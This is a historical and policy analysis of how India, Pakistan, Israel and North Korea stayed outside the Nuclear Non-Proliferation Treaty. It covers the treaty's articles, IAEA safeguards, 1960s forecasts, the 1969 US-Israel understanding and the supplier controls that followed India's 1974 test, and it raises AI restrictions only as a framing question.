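# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Outsiders: What India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea Did to the Regime, and What That Implies for an AI Restriction Some States Refuse

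## What the treaty requires and how to judge whether outsiders weakened it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature on 1 July 1968, and it came into force on 5 March 1970. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept the weapons they already had and agreed to negotiate about giving them up. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material.

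Four states with nuclear weapons stand outside this arrangement. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined in 1985 but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Governments have built a wider regime of inspections, export controls, sanctions and alliances around the treaty, and people have long disagreed about whether a few armed outsiders undermine the whole regime or do only local damage. The same question now comes up for AI, since any agreed limit on developing the most capable systems would have to survive a refusal by a state that could build them anyway.

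### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has a preamble and eleven short articles. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them. Article II bars the other members from receiving such weapons, building them or seeking help to build them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a member cannot defend a test by saying it was for civil engineering.

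The word "control" in Articles I and II matters to alliances. The United States keeps perhaps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe for allied aircraft to deliver in a war, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly estimate for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The usual defence of this practice under the two articles is that the bombs stay in American custody.

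The treaty's non-proliferation rules have gaps. Only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have a duty not to help others build a bomb. Article II does not stop a non-nuclear-weapon member from assisting someone else's programme, provided that it seeks no weapon for itself, and the export rule in Article III covers only part of such help. The treaty also does not bind states that have not joined, so a holdout that sells bomb designs to a member breaks no NPT obligation, although the buyer does.

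Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon member to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. A state that joins today must begin negotiating the agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The five nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligation. The article's second paragraph affects the holdouts through their suppliers. No member may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce fissile material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. This condition doesn't extend to whatever else the buyer owns, so a holdout could run one reactor under inspection and another without it. India's stocks are still split this way. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, prepared by the International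 Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that 0.4 tonnes of India's separated plutonium are under safeguards and about 11 tonnes of its civilian plutonium are outside them, with an error margin of 6 tonnes on the larger figure.

In return for these restraints, Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. The right holds only in conformity with Articles I and II, but a member that complies can hold far more weapon-usable material than an outsider, as long as inspectors can account for it. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, all under safeguards, with about 36 tonnes stored in France and Britain. Israel's entire plutonium stock, the basis of an arsenal of about 90 warheads, is close to 0.9 tonnes.

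Article VI is the other half of what non-nuclear states were promised in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The International Court of Justice held unanimously in 1996 that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but the five have not done so. Kristensen and Korda put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and it is still falling because Russia and the United States continue to dismantle retired weapons. Stockpiles available for use rose by about 130 over the year to 9,745, partly because they revised their count of Russian weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026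 without a successor. Much of the resentment among NPT members comes from this failure to disarm, and it would exist even if India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had never built a bomb.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested in 1964. India first tested in 1974, seven years too late. Israel has no known test, and the definition requires one. The treaty therefore treats India, Pakistan and Israel as non-nuclear-weapon states, so they can join only by giving up their arsenals.

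Article VIII makes it nearly impossible for members to change the 1967 cutoff date that defines a nuclear-weapon state. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the amendment is circulated, so any one of those governments can block it. Even an amendment that passes binds only the states that ratify it.

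Leaving is much easier. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events. The article contains no procedure for rejecting the state's reasons and no provision on reactors and material it acquired while it was a member. The same article provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty would last, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking its rules, so punishment has to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own.

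### Why inspectors count fissile material

A bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Getting this material has long been the main obstacle for a weapons programme, and the rate of production largely determines how fast the programme advances. Both materials start from natural uranium, only about 0.7 per cent of which is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Enrichment plants, which now nearly always use gas centrifuges, raise that share. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to up to 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer more than 90. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Both routes need industrial plants that also serve civilian purposes, which is why the right to peaceful nuclear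 energy in Article IV is in tension with the ban on acquiring weapons in Article II.

Safeguards focus on this bottleneck, and IAEA inspectors count nuclear material rather than warheads. A state declares what it holds and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. The treaty's preamble refers to using instruments "at certain strategic points" in the flow of material. Inspectors count in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount at which the possibility of building a bomb cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A plant would need at least 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium to obtain that much, even if it extracted every atom of uranium-235, and real plants leave some behind. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 lists 158 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium in non-nuclear-weapon states under comprehensive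 safeguards, or about 4 tonnes of uranium-235.

The thresholds are conventions, not sharp physical lines. The IAEA treats uranium as directly usable in weapons from 20 per cent enrichment, but studies cited in the SIPRI appendix find that a practical weapon is possible above 10 per cent. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel also works, even in a first-generation design, though weapon designers would not choose it. A method that starts from a state's own declaration is weakest against undeclared plants.

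### Who is in and who is out

The UN counts 191 parties to the NPT. UN Geneva (2026) gave that number before the April 2026 review conference, as did Kimball and Flatoff (2026) in *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference*, for the Arms Control Association. The total is made up of 189 UN member states, the Holy See and Palestine, which in 2015 became the most recent party to join. It includes North Korea, although the legal effect of that country's withdrawal is still disputed (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Without North Korea, the number is 190. If North Korea is still a party, its arsenal is a continuing breach of Article II, but if it has left, the NPT does not bar it from keeping the bomb.

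India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined the treaty. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons.

| Outsider | Treaty status | First known test, or sign of capability | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Test in 1974 | About 190 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Test in 1998 | About 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | No known test; the Dimona reactor started up in the early 1960s | About 90 |
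| North Korea | Joined 1985; announced withdrawal in 2003, still in dispute | Test in 2006 | About 60, with material for at least 90 |

Kristensen and Korda estimated the warhead figures from what is visible of each state's forces and from the fissile material it has probably produced. They warn of considerable uncertainty about Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as opacity. For North Korea, even the amount of fissile material is uncertain, since outside estimates of its highly enriched uranium run from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. In their estimates for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) reach the same world total, but this is not independent confirmation because both sets of estimates have the same principal compilers.

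The four states have about 510 warheads between them, roughly 4 per cent of the world's total. Their effect on the regime therefore depends much less on the size of their stockpiles than on how other states responded.

### Five tests of hollowing out

A treaty is hollowed out when its rules stop influencing what states do, even if its members and wording stay the same. The NPT's 190 or 191 members and its text, unamended since 1968, are therefore no evidence that its rules still influence states. Five tests measure conduct more directly, but a bad result on any of them counts against the outsiders only if they contributed to it.

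The most direct test is whether other states followed the outsiders into nuclear weapons, which analysts call reactive proliferation, or the domino effect. By the treaty's definition there were five nuclear-weapon states at the start of 1967, and there are nine nuclear-armed states now, but the count doesn't show why each state armed. A government may be arming against one of the recognised five rather than in response to an outsider. Kristensen and Korda write that India's planners have put growing emphasis over the past decade on longer-range weapons that appear to be aimed at China, even though the rivalry with Pakistan still weighs heavily. The count also misses programmes that governments began and dropped, and states that built part of the machinery and stopped. The SIPRI appendix lists uranium-enrichment plants in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands, some of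 them idle or tiny. A commercial plant in Germany is hardly evidence of a domino effect, but the purpose of plants elsewhere is much harder to determine.

Outsiders can also do harm as suppliers. The test is whether they passed on material, designs, machinery or finished weapons, and whether the recipients were members who broke their own promises by accepting them. A defence pact that Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed in September 2025 is a borderline case. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, suggested that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but reportedly also said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact. A senior Saudi official said that it covered all military means. Saudi Arabia has been a member since 1988, so taking delivery of a warhead, or control over one, would breach Article II. Accepting a promise of protection would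 not, just as it does not for America's allies. On the public evidence, Pakistan has made no such transfer under the pact, though a member may now be looking to an outsider for the kind of protection that the five recognised nuclear states used to provide.

The third thing to look for is members leaving or cheating. Departures are easy to count, and only North Korea has announced one. Article X also requires a departing state to give its reasons in its notice, though these may be self-serving. Cheating is harder to measure because governments hide it, so a rise in known cases can mean more violations or better inspections. It also matters why a member cheated. If it broke its promise because of a war with a non-nuclear neighbour, the violation is little evidence that the outsiders weakened the treaty.

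Bending the treaty's rules for an outsider is a subtler kind of damage. Article VIII makes formal amendment so difficult that any bending will show up in practice, above all in who may buy reactors and fuel, and on what terms. If an outsider obtains the trade that Article IV offers members without the full inspections that Article III requires of them, members have one less reason to have joined. One can argue in favor of such a deal that an outsider that accepts some of the rules is better than one that accepts none. Judging whether the deal weakened the treaty requires looking at what the outsider gave up in exchange and whether other states then asked for the same terms.

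The last test is whether members kept tightening and enforcing the rules. More intrusive inspections, stricter export controls and sanctions that cost the states imposing them would all suggest that the regime was still working. The same event can be evidence of both weakening and strengthening, since an outsider's bomb test or illicit sale may frighten members into adopting stricter rules, and a regime that repairs itself after each shock is not hollow in any useful sense. Military force is harder to classify because it can serve the aim of non-proliferation while destroying the means of verifying it. Israel, an outsider, and the United States attacked the nuclear sites of Iran, a member, in June 2025 and again in early 2026. By March 2026 the SIPRI appendix listed the status of Iran's highly enriched uranium as "unsafeguarded", although inspectors had been measuring it to the tenth of a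 kilogram a year before.

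## 1961 to 1970: Why India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join

Ireland began the campaign for a treaty. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, put the first of several resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons to the UN General Assembly in 1958, and in 1961 the Assembly adopted one that called on governments to negotiate an agreement. Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Many American officials expected that number to grow quickly and expected some states to refuse any agreement.

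### What American officials expected

President John F. Kennedy gave the best-known forecast of nuclear proliferation on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1963), he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and said that a president in the 1970s could face 15, 20 or 25.

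People who cite this forecast tend to leave out its condition. Kennedy was arguing for the test-ban talks, and he said it might happen "unless we are successful" in them. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, wrote in a Jordan Times column, *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, that Kennedy had predicted around 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. That figure is the top of Kennedy's range, and Nye left out the condition.

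A month before the press conference, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a memorandum with lower numbers. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a Brookings Institution survey of sixty years of nuclear forecasts, reports that McNamara thought at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade, and that more could follow as the cost of a weapon fell by a factor of two to five. His eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He rated China's desire for the bomb as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and the others' as low or unclear. Kennedy made no such distinction in public, and Yusuf thinks this is why his remarks alarmed independent experts.

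The intelligence agencies were calmer. *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a secret CIA estimate dated 28 June 1963, found that eight countries besides France could build nuclear weapons and delivery systems within ten years. A minimal programme, producing one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. Yet the analysts believed that only China had started one, and they did not expect widespread proliferation in the next ten years. They thought political determination and strategic aims would matter more than wealth or technical skill. Two of the eight countries differ from those in McNamara's forecast, and the conclusion is much milder, although Yusuf describes the estimate as a repeat of that forecast.

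| Country | Time to a first device after a decision | What the analysts expected in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Would stay out by choice | Joined the NPT in 1969 |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Would probably try to build a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it | Had a weapon by 1967; never joined |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Uncertain | Joined in 1970 |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | No sign of plans for its own weapons | Joined in 1975 |
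| India | 4–5 years | Would bring its programme close to a weapon without deciding to build one | Tested in 1974; never joined |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Highly unlikely to build weapons | Joined in 1975 |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Unlikely to start within ten years | Joined in 1976 |
| China | Test possible in 1964 | Already had a weapons programme | Tested in October 1964; outside the NPT until 1992 |

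The analysts did well. India tested eleven years after the estimate, just outside the period it covered. Kennedy had feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. At the end of that year there were seven: the four he had counted, China, India (which had tested once) and Israel (which had an undeclared arsenal).

China's nuclear test on 16 October 1964 made officials much more pessimistic. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, and in January 1965 it told him that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". The committee feared that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) would probably decide to do the same, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect Germany and other European countries to hold back. It thought this process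 might begin within months. Outside government, the British writer Leonard Beaton had argued in 1962 that the right incentives could deter new nuclear powers. In 1966 he named eight countries that could get the bomb between 1975 and 1985 and put the possible total for 1995 at 32.

Yusuf's main explanation for forecasts like these, particularly the early ones, is that forecasters mistook the ability to build a bomb for a wish to have one. Every country that eventually built nuclear weapons appeared on their lists, but so did many that never built them, and the predicted dates were usually wrong. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, blames the word "proliferation" itself, arguing that American experts have used the metaphor carelessly since the 1960s and that it has biased their reading of the record. Another explanation, more flattering to the forecasters, is that governments took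 their warnings seriously and acted on them. The low number of nuclear states is consistent with that explanation too, so it can't show on its own that the treaty worked.

American officials did not assume that everyone would sign. In the 1963 estimate, analysts wrote that China would almost certainly refuse a possible "nondiffusion agreement", as the future NPT was then called, and that French and Israeli membership was doubtful. They still thought the agreement worth having, because it would make other non-members more reluctant to start weapons programmes and would strengthen any domestic opponents of the bomb. Gilpatric's committee likewise advised Johnson to go ahead with a ban on all nuclear tests, without France or China if necessary.

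### India

India had the strongest nuclear industry of the three holdouts. It ran a 40-megawatt research reactor, built with Canadian help, that could produce enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, and it was building a plant to separate the plutonium. The reactor contained heavy water that the United States had supplied under safeguards. American analysts pointed out in 1963 that India would soon make enough heavy water to replace it, and would then be free to use the reactor for weapons. They estimated that India could escape outside controls in about two years and have a device two or three years after that.

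Politics was the main restraint on India. American analysts thought it was unlikely to start a weapons programme while Jawaharlal Nehru remained prime minister, because of moral and political opposition at home and because the money was needed elsewhere. But Nehru died in May 1964, and five months later China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first nuclear bomb. Days after the test, American analysts put the chance that India would decide on nuclear weapons within a few years at better than even, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a collection of declassified documents.

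Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, allowed preparatory work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosion but also looked for protection abroad. In London in December 1964 he raised the idea that the nuclear powers should protect countries without the bomb, and Indian envoys pursued it in Washington and Moscow until 1967. India was non-aligned and didn't want to become a client state, so it preferred a joint promise of protection from the two superpowers.

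Gilpatric's committee recommended that the United States offer India "credible assurance" of American action if anyone attacked it with nuclear weapons, in exchange for an Indian commitment not to acquire them. The members wanted to avoid a formal guarantee if they could. They also proposed scientific projects to give India the prestige it might otherwise seek from a bomb, and American support for a larger Indian role at the UN as long as India remained non-nuclear. If India chose the bomb, they recommended that the United States reconsider its economic and military aid.

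No such bargain followed. Instead, the Indian government got UN Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968, which welcomed the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to assist any non-nuclear member of the NPT that came under nuclear attack or the threat of it. The promise did not cover countries that stayed out of the treaty, and even for members it depended on the Security Council, where any one of the three could veto action. India and Pakistan both abstained in the vote on the resolution.

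Indian diplomats attacked the draft treaty in Geneva, where the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee was negotiating it. In 1965 India had helped sponsor a General Assembly resolution asking for a balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. V. C. Trivedi, the chief Indian delegate, argued that the drafts lacked this balance because the nuclear powers could keep making weapons without accepting inspections, while everyone else gave up both nuclear weapons and the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. This objection is remembered as the complaint that the treaty "disarmed the unarmed". India wanted the nuclear powers to stop producing weapons at the same time as the others renounced them, and it regarded a promise to negotiate, which became Article VI, as far too little.

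Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966, told Parliament in April 1968 that India would decide for itself on the basis of its national security. When the General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, India was one of 21 states that abstained.

India's argument about fairness may have been cover for a wish to keep the bomb within reach. American analysts had seen India moving towards the nuclear threshold as early as 1963, before the treaty existed. But Nehru had called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, so India did not invent its case for disarmament in response to the treaty. India also moved more slowly than a government determined to build a weapon would have. The National Security Archive, citing George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), notes that India took almost ten years after the Chinese test to develop and explode a device, and many more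 to turn it into a weapon.

I find it hard to separate the two motives because they led to the same vote, but security was probably enough by itself. The treaty's 1967 cutoff permanently recognised China's bomb and would have ruled out an Indian one, and nobody had offered India protection it trusted.

### Pakistan

Pakistan voted for the treaty in the General Assembly in June 1968 but refused to sign it because India had not signed. Pakistan was much smaller than India and had fought it over Kashmir in 1965. That year its foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that if India built the bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to in order to get one too. The United States, Pakistan's ally, had responded to the war by cutting off arms to both sides, which gave Pakistan little reason to rely on American protection.

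In late 1965 the US State Department's intelligence bureau judged that Pakistan would probably decide to acquire nuclear weapons if an Indian programme emerged, and that it would turn to China for help, perhaps asking for a security guarantee, finished weapons, fissile material or technical aid. In January 1966 the combined US intelligence agencies estimated that Pakistan was some time away from a bomb and could not build one without outside help, Yusuf reports.

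India's refusal therefore led Pakistan to stay out too, before the treaty was even in force. This domino effect stopped with Pakistan. Afghanistan, which borders Pakistan, and Nepal, which borders India, had both ratified by the time the NPT came into force in March 1970.

### Israel and the understanding of 1969

Israel refused to join because its government wanted to keep its military superiority over the Arab states, which had far larger populations. France sold it the means, a reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert. By 1961 American intelligence had "considerable evidence" that Israel was developing a weapons capability. Five days after his remarks about 25 nuclear powers, Kennedy ordered officials to improve their intelligence on the programme and to arrange a prompt and thorough inspection of the reactor, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (1963).

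American scientists visited Dimona about once a year for the rest of the decade, but the visits did not stop the work or give U.S. officials a clear view of it. In December 1964 the CIA told Gilpatric's committee that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons. In January 1966 analysts concluded that Israel had stockpiled enough unsafeguarded uranium for a few weapons but had not yet made any. The historian Avner Cohen found in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), the standard account, that Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967.

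The committee had advised Johnson to keep assuring Israel that the United States would not let Egypt overrun it, but to withdraw that assurance, the strongest leverage available, if Israel developed a nuclear weapon. Richard Nixon's administration faced that choice in 1969. Israeli leaders had promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, but The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon papers show US alarm over Israel's nuclear program* quotes a memorandum by Joseph Sisco, an assistant secretary of state, reporting that Israel was "rapidly developing a capability to produce and deploy nuclear weapons". Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, had also told Paul Warnke of the Defense Department in late 1968 that a weapon Israel had neither tested nor announced would not count as "introduced".

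In early 1969, Paul Warnke of the Defense Department called Israel's nuclear programme the most dangerous phenomenon in an already dangerous region. Through the spring and summer, officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council staff discussed how to restrain Israel. One option was to delay the Phantom fighter jets the United States had already agreed to sell it. Burr and Cohen (2014), who published the records of the debate in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program*, write that senior officials came close to a consensus on the threat and that Nixon overrode them.

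Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, set out his reasoning on Israel's nuclear program in a memorandum of 7 July 1969. He expected Israel to have 24 to 30 French missiles by the end of 1970, ten of them with nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2009). Ideally, he wanted the United States to prevent an Israeli bomb or, failing that, at least to keep it from becoming an established international fact.

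Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, at the White House on 26 September 1969. No document describes what they agreed, according to The Washington Times, so historians have reconstructed it from each government's later actions. On Cohen's account, Israel would neither test a weapon nor admit to having one, and in return the United States would tolerate the programme and stop pressing Israel to sign the NPT. The visits to Dimona ended, but the White House did not tell lower-level officials, and some still thought in May 1970 that the visits might resume, according to a summary of the documents reprinted by the History News Network. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it. This policy of opacity is still in place.

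The understanding was the first time a government made an exception to the regime for a state outside it. The United States had drafted the treaty with the Soviet Union, and while it was completing its own ratification, its president privately agreed to overlook Israel's arsenal. No other state could cite the exemption as a precedent, because it was secret.

Opacity may also have limited the damage in the region. The 1963 analysts had expected Egypt to make a major effort to match an Israeli bomb, and Cohen and others have argued that an untested, undeclared weapon put Arab governments under less pressure to respond. Egypt signed the NPT on the day it opened but did not ratify it until 1981. By the spring of 1969 every Arab state except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed, according to a White House memorandum quoted by Israel National News. But the same analysts thought Egypt lacked most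 of what a weapons programme needs and could not build a bomb on its own for at least ten years, so opacity explains only part of this restraint.

### The other absentees and the rule that let the treaty start

India, Pakistan and Israel stood out less in 1970 than they do now, because several other states also refused to join. France and China did not join until 1992, although both could have joined earlier as nuclear-weapon states. France said it would behave as if it had signed, while China denounced the treaty as a way to protect the superpowers' monopoly. Argentina and Brazil objected, much as India did, that the treaty discriminated against states without the bomb, and both wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. Brazil's position was odd, since it had proposed a nuclear-free zone for South America a few years earlier. South Africa, a major uranium producer, also refused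 to join.

Japan and West Germany signed but took years to ratify. The West German government had strongly criticized the draft in 1966, partly because it feared that inspections would put its nuclear industry at a disadvantage. The American embassy in Bonn was nonetheless confident that West Germany would not seek its own weapons unless the postwar order changed radically, for example through a reversal of American security policy in Europe. Japan was also under American protection, so both countries had the dependable guarantee that India had sought without success, and both eventually joined. A guarantee was neither necessary nor sufficient, however, since Sweden joined without one and France built its bomb inside the Western alliance.

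These absences could have stopped the treaty if its drafters had required those states to join. Under Article IX, it came into force once the three governments that keep its official records (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and 40 other signatories had ratified it, so no other state could block it alone. Of the eight countries that the CIA's analysts had thought capable of building a bomb, only Canada and Sweden were bound when the treaty took effect.

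The rule's weakness is that a treaty can take effect without most of the states it is chiefly meant to restrain. But the alternative has turned out worse: the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and it is still not in force.

Political scientists have since tried to explain why some states joined the NPT early, others late and a few never. In *Leaders and Laggards*, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar stress security and economic concerns. Their explanation fits the holdouts well, since each had an armed or hostile neighbour and no protector it fully trusted. The American and Soviet governments also rewarded some of their clients for signing and threatened others. The understanding with Israel, under which the United States stopped pressing it to sign, shows how much this pressure mattered.

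Governments also wanted to know whether others would keep their promises before they made their own. That concern does not seem to have been decisive, because some undecided states joined even though three capable states had refused. Australia, which had considered building a bomb, ratified in 1973. Switzerland, which had also kept the option open, ratified in 1977, after India had tested a nuclear device.

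## 1974 to 1990: India's test, supplier controls and two covert programmes

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Thar Desert in Rajasthan and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. But the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the reactor ran on American heavy water, which India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. A state could evidently refuse the treaty and still build a bomb with materials and equipment from its members. Over the next four years the exporting countries tried to write rules that would prevent a repeat.

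### How India got its plutonium

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply the reactor, called CIRUS after its Canadian, Indian and US backers. The IAEA did not yet exist, so there were no international safeguards to attach to the sale, as Dawn notes. *Exporting Disaster* (Martin 1996), a critique written for a Canadian campaign against nuclear power, says Canada modelled CIRUS on its own NRX reactor, whose purpose was to make plutonium for American weapons. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant, and it used heavy water to slow the neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. India then separated the plutonium from the spent fuel at its own plant in Trombay, near Bombay.

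In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the American embassy in New Delhi on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) recalled that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy and its use "for peaceful purposes". Indian officials held that peaceful purposes included explosives. This reading wasn't absurd at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes to dig canals and stimulate gas fields with nuclear explosions, and Article V of the NPT promises members the benefits of such explosions. But a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and the contracts did not address this.

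Both suppliers noticed the problem before the test. Canadian officials learned in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device. In late 1970 the State Department told India that it could not distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test and that either would violate the two countries' agreements. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave India a similar warning about Canadian plutonium. By then India had received the reactor and the heavy water, so the suppliers had little leverage to enforce their warnings.

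The United States also gave the matter little attention. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), State Department analysts wrote in January 1972 that India could probably hide preparations for a test because American intelligence was making only a modest effort to find them. On 1 September 1972 an interagency group sent Henry Kissinger a study that recommended trying to avert or delay a test, but he did not act on it. According to George Perkovich's reconstruction, Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that month. Five months before the explosion, the American embassy reported that an early test had become less likely.

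CIRUS exposed several weaknesses. The contracts left "peaceful" undefined, the safeguards on the reactor were minimal, and no rule obliged India to accept inspections at its other plants. The suppliers also had no common policy, so a buyer refused by one could try another.

### What the suppliers closed and what they left open

Exporters had begun work on a common policy before the test. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, had been deciding which goods fell under the treaty's export rule in Article III. In September 1974 it published a "trigger list" of items, such as reactors and equipment for making fissile material, whose sale would require IAEA safeguards. The list gave the treaty's vague wording a practical meaning, but it left out know-how because Article III does not mention technology. France, a major exporter, was not on the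 committee because it had refused to join the NPT. American officials worried that other suppliers would ignore the list if France could undercut them.

Kissinger, by now secretary of state, decided in August 1974 to bring the main nuclear exporters together outside the treaty. He told his staff that he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and that countries closer to the danger should share the work. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that the project depended heavily on France, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials feared looking like members of a cartel of nuclear "haves". They agreed to come only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential, and not apply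 its decisions to contracts already signed. The last promise exempted France's sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan and a large West German deal with Brazil.

Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. This was the start of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). By November they had agreed on guidelines with four main requirements:

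- The buyer's government must promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose.
- Trigger-list items must go only to plants under IAEA safeguards, and the list now included the know-how to run a centrifuge plant.
- Suppliers must show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an exported enrichment plant must not go above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.
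- The buyer must physically protect the material and obtain similar promises before passing anything on.

The ban on all explosions closed the gap that India had used. But the suppliers could not agree whether a buyer must put all its nuclear plants under inspection or only those that used the imported goods. Canada wanted all plants inspected, an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. France replied that this would amount to imposing the NPT on countries that had refused it, and the others gave way. A holdout could therefore still run imported reactors under inspection and its own plants without inspection.

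Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, draws on newly opened British archives and calls the NSG of the 1970s an incomplete regime. The group did not require full-scope safeguards, control dual-use goods (ordinary industrial items that can also serve a weapons programme) or set up a system for sharing information about suspicious buyers. It doubled its membership in 1976 and 1977, and the IAEA published the group's voluntary guidelines in February 1978, partly to answer complaints about a secret cartel. The group then stopped meeting until 1991. Stewart blames France's opposition to full-scope safeguards, and also the decision to suspend the whole group over that dispute when it could have worked on other problems.

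Some governments went further on their own. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test, ended it for good in 1976, and began to demand full-scope safeguards from its other customers. The Soviet Union took over part of the supply to India. The National Security Archive, drawing on Hungarian diplomatic records, reports that Soviet officials had tried to talk India out of testing but did not criticise it afterwards, and that they took care to sell only safeguarded goods. India therefore kept a supplier, although some of its reactors came under tighter inspection.

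The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 gave non-nuclear-weapon states two years to accept full-scope safeguards if they wanted American reactors or fuel. India refused, even though the United States had contracted in the 1960s to fuel its power station at Tarapur. President Jimmy Carter approved one more shipment in 1980, and the Senate let it through by two votes. France took over as the supplier in 1982. The act kept American goods out of unsafeguarded programmes but could not stop other countries from supplying them. The fuel at Tarapur remained under inspection, which limited the loss to the regime, but India had kept its foreign fuel supply without accepting full-scope safeguards.

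### The 1974 forecast

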